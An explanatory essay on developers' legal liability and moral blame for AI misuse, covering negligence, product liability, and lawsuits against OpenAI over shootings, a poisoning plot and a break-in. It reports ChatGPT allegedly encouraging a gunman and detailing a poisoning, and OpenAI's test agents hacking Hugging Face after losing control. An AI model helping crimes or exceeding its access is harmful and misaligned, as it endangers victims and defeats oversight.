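A developer is in breach if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The law doesn't require perfection, so one request that slips past a classifier doesn't prove a breach. A court may consider what other companies do, but it isn't bound by common practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although many other tugs had none either. A developer therefore can't excuse a hasty release just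 by showing that its rivals were hasty too. The holds by Anthropic and OpenAI could raise the standard for other companies, because a victim can cite them to show that waiting was possible.

To prove causation, the family has to show that the patient would have lived if the developer had been careful. If the criminal would have got the same program from a free open-weight model, a refusal would not have saved the patient. This question is the legal counterpart of marginal risk, but it is easier to investigate because it concerns one attacker, and the court may have his chat records.

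Finally, the damage must be a kind the law compensates. Death and physical injury qualify, but American courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a large gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. The family of a patient harmed by a cyberattack could therefore have a claim even if a company that lost a week's sales in the same attack did not. This may be one reason the first misuse lawsuits concern shootings and a poisoning.

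### When a crime breaks the link

A developer's main defence in a misuse case is that the criminal's own free choice caused the harm. Even a careless developer can argue this. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act, and a deliberate crime is the strongest kind.

A developer may argue that the criminal who misused its model, not the developer, caused the harm. This defence often fails if the crime was foreseeable, and it is weakest when the precaution the developer neglected was meant to prevent that crime. Developers install misuse classifiers to stop criminals, so a developer that carelessly left its classifier switched off would struggle to argue that criminal misuse was unforeseeable.

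The best American precedent on liability for supplying information is probably the Docusearch case. In 1999 a man bought a young woman's workplace address from Docusearch, an internet company that traced people, and went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a company selling such information must take reasonable care towards the person it concerns, because stalking is a foreseeable result. A chatbot developer is in a somewhat better legal position, since most questions to a chatbot are harmless and don't single out a victim.

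It is harder to say how specific the foresight has to be. The law doesn't hold makers of kitchen knives liable for stabbings, even though they know some buyers will commit them. Courts usually look for something more, such as a warning about a particular person. A developer that knew only that someone might misuse its model has a better defence than one that had read a user's plans.

### A delay as evidence

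A developer that held a model back can use its records to show a court that it looked for danger and gave up revenue to reduce it. A jury would probably count that as care, especially if the developer fixed the problem it had named. But the same records prove that the developer foresaw the danger, which weakens the intervening-act defence.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Claude Mythos, and in June it put a version of Mythos on general sale. If a customer had then used that version for a serious cyberattack, Anthropic could not have called the attack unforeseeable, and the dispute would have been about whether the new safeguards were good enough. A delay thus shifts the argument from whether the developer knew about the risk to what it did about it. This helps a developer that used the time to reduce the risk and hurts one that released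 the model unchanged.

Plaintiffs already use developers' own documents against them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their daughter off her epilepsy medicine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which treat copyright as a limit users can't override but give the guidance on medical advice less force. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the stronger protection. That case doesn't involve misuse against others, but the same argument would apply to a developer that had blocked one dangerous function and not another.

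Writing fewer warnings would be risky for a developer, because a court also asks what a reasonable developer should have known. A company that never tested a frontier model for hacking ability would look careless.

The rules of evidence partly protect a company that delays a model after an accident. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use precautions a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent, and California has a similar rule. People suing over the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 probably can't use OpenAI's training pause the next month as proof of fault. Somebody harmed in a later incident could still use the pause to show that OpenAI knew of the risk.

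### How much waiting does care require?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. An owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Here is how that would work for a release, again with invented numbers. A month's delay costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

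(1% − 0.5%) × $50 billion = $250 million

The expected saving of $250 million exceeds the $200 million cost of the delay, so reasonable care favours waiting. If half the potential attackers could use another model instead, the delay would stop only the other half. The expected saving would fall to $125 million, and the formula would no longer require waiting. The saving equals the cost when 20% of the attackers have an alternative.

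When two developers release equivalent models at the same time, each can point to the other's model and argue that waiting alone would have achieved too little, even if together they could have prevented the harm by waiting.

It is also unclear what the $200 million should include. If the developer's customers buy from a rival for a month, the developer loses the money but the public loses much less. An economist would count only the loss to society, while a developer's lawyer would count the developer's entire loss.

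Courts reason this way only loosely. Judges cite Hand's formula and weigh the same factors, but they normally tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Nobody could prove the 1% or the 0.5%. If the true fall were from 0.8% to 0.5%, the saving would be $150 million and the answer would change. Putting the calculation in writing might also hurt the company. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had calculated that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost.

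### Defective products

A victim can win a product liability claim without proving carelessness, by showing that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings and that the defect caused the injury. Bystanders can sue as well as customers. The test for a design defect is often closer to Hand's formula than the test for negligence is, because courts compare a design's risks and benefits and ask whether a safer design was feasible. A victim could argue that a model with better classifiers was a safer design, and that a few weeks' delay would have made it feasible.

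OpenAI replies that ChatGPT isn't a product. A 1991 federal appeals court decision gives this some support. The court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because product liability law doesn't cover the ideas and expression in a book. But in 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that it concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its messages. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

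A California judge drew a similar line on 9 June 2026 when refusing to overturn a jury verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports the judge's view that the evidence supported harm from Instagram's design features, regardless of the content the child saw. Lawyers suing AI companies will try to use the same distinction, but it may be harder to apply to a chatbot, which produces the content itself. That difference also hurts the developer, because Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, fits a chatbot's own answers poorly.

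Even if ChatGPT legally counts as a product, its developer can argue in a misuse case that the criminal caused the harm, not the defect.

### Public nuisance and helping a criminal

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety or clean air. Governments favor this claim because they can ask a judge to order a company to stop without proving an injury to each person. Results have varied widely. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product.

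A more serious accusation is aiding and abetting, which means that the developer knowingly helped a criminal. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions make this hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court held that the companies had treated the group much like any other users, and that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the crime. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court found that Mexico had not adequately alleged that the gunmakers wanted those illegal sales to succeed.

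A developer that offers one model to millions of people and tries to block criminals looks much more like Twitter than an accomplice. That would change if its staff knew what a particular user was planning and deliberately kept helping. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed an aiding-and-abetting claim to proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals.

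Neither Supreme Court decision rules out negligence claims, which don't require proof that the defendant wanted to help the wrongdoer. *Smith & Wesson* also concerned a 2005 law that shields gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, and AI developers have no equivalent protection.

### Lawsuits over crimes by users

OpenAI faces three main sets of misuse claims. Nobody has tested the allegations at trial.

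| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A shooting in April 2025 in which two people died | A shooting on 10 February 2026 in which eight victims died | Alleged poisoning of James Gates in 2025, which he survived |
| Main allegation | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan | OpenAI noticed the danger and did not tell the police | ChatGPT helped Gates's wife plan to kill him |
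| Court | Federal, Florida | Federal, California | State, California |
| Latest reported step | OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended claims | The judge refused on 3 December to keep most of the chat records secret | Gates filed the suit; no ruling reported |

OpenAI's defences in the Florida cases follow the parts of a negligence claim quite closely. In September, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI replied that established law still doesn't recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU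 Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The argument about factual information is strong if ChatGPT only repeated what a search engine would have shown, but much weaker if it encouraged an attack or adapted its advice to one. OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. One victim's widow has responded that the guarantee can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

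Florida itself sued on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts against Altman and five OpenAI companies, and notes that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation in April, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September he asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. His suit comes closest to a claim that OpenAI should have waited. In its press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. If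 the state can produce those warnings, they could hurt OpenAI in court as much as records of a delayed release would, but without showing that the company had taken care.

Florida's suit could complicate its prosecution of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, for whom it seeks the death penalty. The law allows both cases because more than one person can be responsible for a death. But WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers want the state's files on OpenAI, including anything that bears on his guilt or punishment. His trial is due to begin in June 2027.

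The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument about foreseeability. OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account.

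Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district filed the 41 suits. Thirty followed a failed mediation, which British Columbia's premier accused OpenAI of abandoning, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued in California later in September. Its attorney general complained that the company would not hand over the shooter's conversations, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

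One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, relies on a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It adds that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack. These points matter even if a court extends the therapist's duty to chatbots, because that duty has so far depended on a threat against an identifiable person.

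Causation is also uncertain, because the plaintiffs would have to show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. A broad duty to report would also create the same false-positive problem that misuse classifiers have. A company that reported every alarming conversation would mostly report people who were never going to attack anyone. This objection is weaker if employees had already reviewed this account and recommended reporting it.

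The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has so far ruled only on secrecy, not on liability. OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect a Canadian police investigation. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she refused and ordered the plaintiffs' complaints to be made public on 8 December, except for instructions for making weapons and one person's name. On 17 December she is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia, where courts limit damages for pain and suffering.

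The North Carolina suit alleges the most detailed help. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* reports that, according to James Gates, ChatGPT suggested substances to his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, along with ways to deliver and conceal them and doses calculated for his weight. The authorities have accused her of attempted murder. If the records support his account, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that she used only general facts. But nothing reported so far suggests that the company knew of the plan at the time. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police.

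Several other cases come close to misuse. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and both estates sued. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside his mother's, but the ruling was about whether the two cases could run at once, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His mother's case has joined a group of product liability suits in San Francisco, which mostly concern users who harmed themselves (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). If the court there decides that ChatGPT is a product, that would also help victims of crimes.

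These suits concern ordinary conversations with a product already on sale, not the dangers for which Anthropic held back Mythos. A victim of a large cyberattack would face different problems, above all the limits on recovering financial losses.

### Lawsuits over models under test

OpenAI's own agents did the damage in the July break-in at Hugging Face, during a test. In the suits over the break-in, the company therefore can't point to a customer's crime as an intervening act.

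A California law, AB 316, also bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. Other defences remain available, so a developer can still argue that a user's crime was to blame. The law therefore matters much more when a model misbehaves by itself than when a person misuses it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. The group is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

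LASST wasn't the victim of the hack, and Hugging Face hasn't joined the suit. To sue for unfair competition, LASST has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack, and this argument may succeed because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST also has to prove knowledge, even though AB 316 removes one of OpenAI's possible defences. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group alleges OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

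California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue on behalf of the public. His suit of 16 November claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, though these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Vanguard reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the state's inquiries and answering its subpoenas mostly with public information.

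Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total might be higher if a court counted misleading statements separately. The orders he seeks matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from unlawful conduct.

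OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. The last point is fair, given the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but the tugboat case shows that a whole industry can be careless at once. No court has ruled on either suit. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and those suits concern harm suffered or caused by users, not OpenAI's tests.

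### The new European rules

The EU has the clearest rule on a manufacturer's liability when a criminal contributes to the harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive gives the example of a hacker exploiting a product's security weakness.

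This doesn't make a developer liable for every crime committed with its model. The victim still has to prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the damage. A classifier that misses one ingenious jailbreak may not be defective. But a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though its own published warnings would make that difficult.

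The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A patient harmed by an attack on a hospital could claim compensation, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income.

Because of the starting date, delaying a model's release can bring it under stricter rules. A model that went on sale in Europe in November comes under the older rules, which didn't clearly cover software, but one held back until January comes under the new rules. The new rules will therefore apply to the models Anthropic was holding back in late 2026 if it releases them in Europe.

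### American statutes and bills

The American frontier AI laws mostly require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and don't compensate victims. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is half a percent of the cost of a month's delay in the example above, so the penalty alone would not persuade a company to wait.

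New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar safety and transparency law. Victims can't sue for damages under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the documents these laws require may help them in a negligence case. If a developer promised a test in its framework and never ran it, that would be good evidence of a breach.

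In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when those models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The effect on developers would depend largely on whether they were liable for any misuse or only for misuse they carelessly allowed. Liability for any misuse would give them a reason to wait even when waiting did more harm than good, and could discourage useful releases. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would settle OpenAI's argument about products by treating AI systems as products under federal law.

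Other bills would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give them immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish enough about how the models work. It would hardly affect liability for crimes by ordinary users. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, would shield frontier developers that publish safety reports from liability for the largest harms, including those from catastrophic misuse, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The $250 million calculation would matter much less under such a law, because a developer that was careless but not reckless would owe nothing.

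### Open weights and leaked access

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses the model, so it will never face the central claim in the Tumbler Ridge case, that the developer read a user's conversations and didn't report them. It can also argue that two free choices came between the release and the harm, one to remove the safeguards and another, perhaps by a different person, to commit the crime.

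A developer that releases a model's weights has no control over the model afterwards, so it gives up the best evidence that it took care. A victim would argue that a careful developer would have hosted the model instead. It is also foreseeable that users will remove the safeguards. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before publishing it, which shows both that it took care and that it foresaw the danger. The small marginal risk it found would also help it contest causation, at least for the kinds of misuse it tested.

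The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably covers a student who publishes a model as a hobby, but it may not cover a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it can become liable as the manufacturer of the changed version.

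A partner that leaks access to a restricted model has a weaker defence than the developer of a freely available one, because the partner agreed to keep the restricted model from others. The developer could sue the partner for breach of contract, and a victim could sue the partner for negligence. A victim could also sue the developer for choosing a careless partner or failing to notice strange activity. Courts seldom excuse one company's carelessness because another company was foreseeably careless too, so both might have to pay damages, which a court would divide between them.

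The unauthorised use of Mythos in April probably won't lead to such a claim, because nobody has reported any damage from it. If the intruders had shut down a hospital, the argument would have resembled one over a stolen vehicle. A driver who leaves the keys in his car often isn't liable for what a thief does with it. But in 1955 California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the owners of an unlocked bulldozer after drunken young men started it and failed to stop it, and it crashed into a house. A runaway bulldozer can do much more harm than a car, so its owners had to guard it more carefully. A developer that has publicly called its model too dangerous for general release has in effect said that the model is more like the bulldozer.

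## Who is morally to blame for later misuse?

The person who misuses a model bears the most blame. The developer shares the blame if it released the model without taking reasonable steps that would have made foreseeable misuse much less likely. Others may share it, such as an executive who set the launch date or a regulator who never read the test results. A court's verdict doesn't settle who is morally to blame, because some wrongs are legal and some blameless people are legally liable.

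### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

When people ask whether a developer was "responsible" for an attack, they may mean that its model contributed to the harm, that it deserves blame, or that it owes the victims something. The answers can differ:

| Case | Contributed to harm? | Deserves blame? | Owes repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful developer's model helps an attacker who found a jailbreak that no reasonable test would have revealed | Yes | No | Perhaps |
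| A developer releases a model knowing that its classifier is broken, and a criminal uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer releases a model knowing that its classifier is broken, and by luck nobody misuses it | No | Yes | No, since there are no victims |

The first case is the hardest. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who gets caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people wouldn't blame him but think he should pay for the furniture. A developer can't plead that its life was in danger, but another reason to make it pay is that it earns money from an activity that puts strangers at risk. It can also buy insurance and pass the cost on to its customers, while a victim may be ruined. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made this point about manufacturers in 1944, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues think it also applies to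 most AI companies (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

The argument is too broad if it makes every seller, even a knife maker, responsible for every crime committed with its products. It is more persuasive when a product creates an unusual danger that its maker understands far better than the people exposed to it, as a frontier model may.

### The criminal's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tracing a harm to its cause usually stop at a free and deliberate human act. If a man sets fire to a forest, we name him as the cause, not the shop that sold him the matches. Carro and Lagnado (2026) note in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that later experiments confirmed this tendency. The intervening-act defence in court rests on the same idea.

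Even if the criminal alone caused the harm, somebody else may have wrongly made it possible, as Hart and Honoré themselves accepted. If a decorator goes out for lunch, leaving a client's front door unlocked, and a thief takes her jewellery, she can fairly blame the decorator as well as the thief, because the lock was there to keep thieves out. For the same reason, a developer that neglects its misuse classifier can fairly be blamed along with whoever misuses the model.

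Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to judge how much blame such a contributor deserves. They draw on emergency medical work in war zones, where aid workers may have to supply a warlord to reach his victims. They argue that a contributor can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as long as he contributes knowingly. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, blame depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the contributor was for his own act, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the purpose. His contribution counts for more if it came late in the chain of events, close to the harm.

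A typical developer doesn't want its customers to commit crimes, but it does release the model voluntarily. Its contribution to the harm might be large, if the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, or trivial. These cases roughly match the distinction in Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) between enabling a harm and facilitating it. Mellema also lists condoning, which would fit a developer that learned of the misuse and did nothing.

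Knowledge is the difficult part of judging complicity. A developer is complicit only if it knew, or carelessly failed to find out, that its model was unusually helpful for a serious crime and that it could do something about it. A developer that releases a model with a known hole in its classifier that a week's work would have closed meets this condition. Knowing that some users are criminals isn't enough. A developer with 100 million users can be almost certain of that, but so can a telephone company, and by that standard nearly everybody who sells something useful would be complicit in crime.

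Lepora and Goodin add that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be right, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A developer might rightly release a model that helps thousands of hospitals even though it expects a few attacks. Critics could ask what blame remains if the release was right. One answer is that the victims still have a complaint, because the release harmed them and mostly benefited others. That is a reason to help them, even if the release was right.

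### "Someone else would have released it anyway"

Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He admitted it is very hard to refute if one judges decisions only by their consequences. He also distinguished it from similar excuses, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover answered the excuse about small contributions with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits twice raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch, and on the second, each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one the second time, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. By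 the same reasoning, a model that costs each of 10 million people an extra $1 a year in fraud does $10 million of harm a year, even if no victim could notice the loss.

In the bandit example, each bandit takes beans that would otherwise have stayed on the plates, so the example doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would have done the same harm. Suppose instead that another bandit stands ready to take every bean the first one leaves. The villagers then lose their lunch whatever the first bandit does, so he adds no harm. A developer's release can likewise add little or no harm if attackers would otherwise have used another company's model, which is the reason to measure marginal risk.

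But this is true only if the other model is about as dangerous, it arrives about as soon, and the other company is acting independently. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), course notes on Glover, explains that he made an exception for "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one. If one lab's release persuades a second lab to stop waiting, the first can't use the second as its excuse.

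A developer can be responsible for its part in an attack even if the attack would have happened without its model. Similarly, a getaway driver is to blame for his part in a robbery even if the gang had three other drivers available. Suppose two labs carelessly release equivalent models on the same day, and a criminal uses one to attack a hospital. If that lab had withheld its model, he would have used the other lab's. If labs were responsible only for the difference they made, neither would be responsible for the attack, even though one of them supplied the model he used.

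Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) gives the best-known case of a person who could be replaced. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

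A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job, because his family would benefit and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted this answer because it treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation. Glover called this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. He worried that a person who follows it may care too much about his own virtue while others suffer the consequences.

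George has a better case for taking the job than a lab has for releasing a dangerous model. There is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the enthusiast out. A lab that releases its model usually doesn't stop a rival from releasing one too, and if both do, criminals blocked by one model can try the other. "Someone else would do it" may therefore be a reasonable argument for a careful researcher deciding whether to join a lab, but a poor one for a lab deciding whether to release a model.

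### Harm that an earlier release would have prevented

Suppose a lab withholds a model, and meanwhile criminals attack a hospital through a software flaw that the model would have found. If the lab is to blame, holding a model back is as morally risky as releasing it. Many philosophers think holding it back is less morally risky, because doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Philippa Foot, for instance, argued that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them.

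James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones only let the boy die, yet he seems as wicked as Smith. The usual reply is that both men had the same vile motive and that Jones could have saved the boy with no effort. The cases therefore show that an omission can be as bad as an act, but not that omissions always are.

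A lab that holds back a model to prevent attacks is very unlike Jones. Its motive is good, and releasing the model to help this one hospital would also have helped attackers elsewhere. But if the lab has already found the flaw in the hospital's software and tells nobody, its conduct is much closer to Jones's, because a private warning would take almost no effort and help no attacker. A developer that waits therefore has a strong duty to report the flaws it finds and a weaker duty to release the model.

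Withdrawing a model that people depend on is also worse than never offering it. A hospital that gave up its old security scanner to use a new model could fairly blame a government or company that cut off its access without warning.

Someone who judges only by consequences would reject most of this. On that view, if a hold prevents 40 units of misuse but leaves 50 units of harm that defenders could have stopped with the model, the hold was a mistake and the lab answers for the difference. Both figures count harm from other people's crimes. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains Williams's objection that utilitarians hold us responsible for too much, including what other people do.

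Whichever view of responsibility a developer takes, it should apply that view to both the benefits of an early release and the crimes committed with the model. Anyone who argues that a lab isn't answerable for misuse because the criminal chose to commit it can't also give the lab full credit for the flaws that customers repair, since those customers made their own choices too.

### Many hands

A lab is made up of people, and it depends on other companies. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected both putting all the blame on the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation but nobody in particular. He preferred to ask whether each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

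In an invented example, a researcher at a lab finds that its classifier lets through requests for hacking help if the user calls them repairs. She reports this to an executive, who releases the model on schedule because a rival is about to launch. The board approves the launch without asking about tests. A cloud company rents servers to the lab without knowing about the problem. A software firm, the deployer, builds the model into its product and skips the account checks to attract customers. One of the product's users then shuts down a hospital's computers with the model's help. The lab had sent the test results to a regulator with the power to delay the release, but nobody there had read them.

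| Who | Blame | Why |
|---|---|---|
| User | The most | Intended the harm |
| Executive | Heavy | Knew of the hole and could have waited |
| Deployer | Considerable | Removed a safeguard for profit, but didn't know of the hole |
| Board | Moderate | Didn't know, but had a duty to ask |
| Regulator | Moderate | Had the results and the power to act |
| Researcher | Little or none | Found the problem and reported it |
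| Cloud host | Little or none | Contributed, but had no reason to suspect anything |

The researcher would deserve more blame if she had softened her report to please her manager, and the cloud host would deserve more if the lab had told it about the hole. Commercial pressure from the rival excuses the executive much less than real compulsion would.

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The user is no less guilty because the executive was reckless, and the executive can't reduce his own blame by accusing more people. Compensation does have a fixed total, so if the attack cost the hospital $10 million, the contributors together owe it $10 million, and each additional payer reduces what the others owe.

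The philosopher Luciano Floridi would be stricter. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes his proposal to hold everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. The cloud host would then have to show why it should be excused. The proposal makes it difficult for contributors to avoid responsibility by pointing to one another, but who is finally held responsible depends heavily on which excuses are allowed. The same paper points out that tool-makers may be unable to foresee or prevent later harm, for example because a user has swapped in a different model, which weakens the case for blaming them even though they contributed.

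Experts broadly agree about who should prevent such harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies usually scored as high. Users got at most a moderate rating, and companies that supply computing power got fairly low ones. But the experts were rating who ought to act in future, partly according to who had the skills and resources, so a regulator with a large duty to prevent attacks can still deserve little blame for a particular one.

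### Two labs that took equal care

Two labs run the same tests, fix the same problems and release equally capable models on the same day. A user happens to find a jailbreak for the first lab's model and uses the model to attack a hospital. Nobody uses the second lab's model in an attack. Is the first lab more to blame?

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this kind of problem moral luck in the 1970s. Most people believe we deserve blame only for what we control, and the two labs controlled the same things. Yet most people also condemn a drunk driver who kills a child much more than one who gets home safely.

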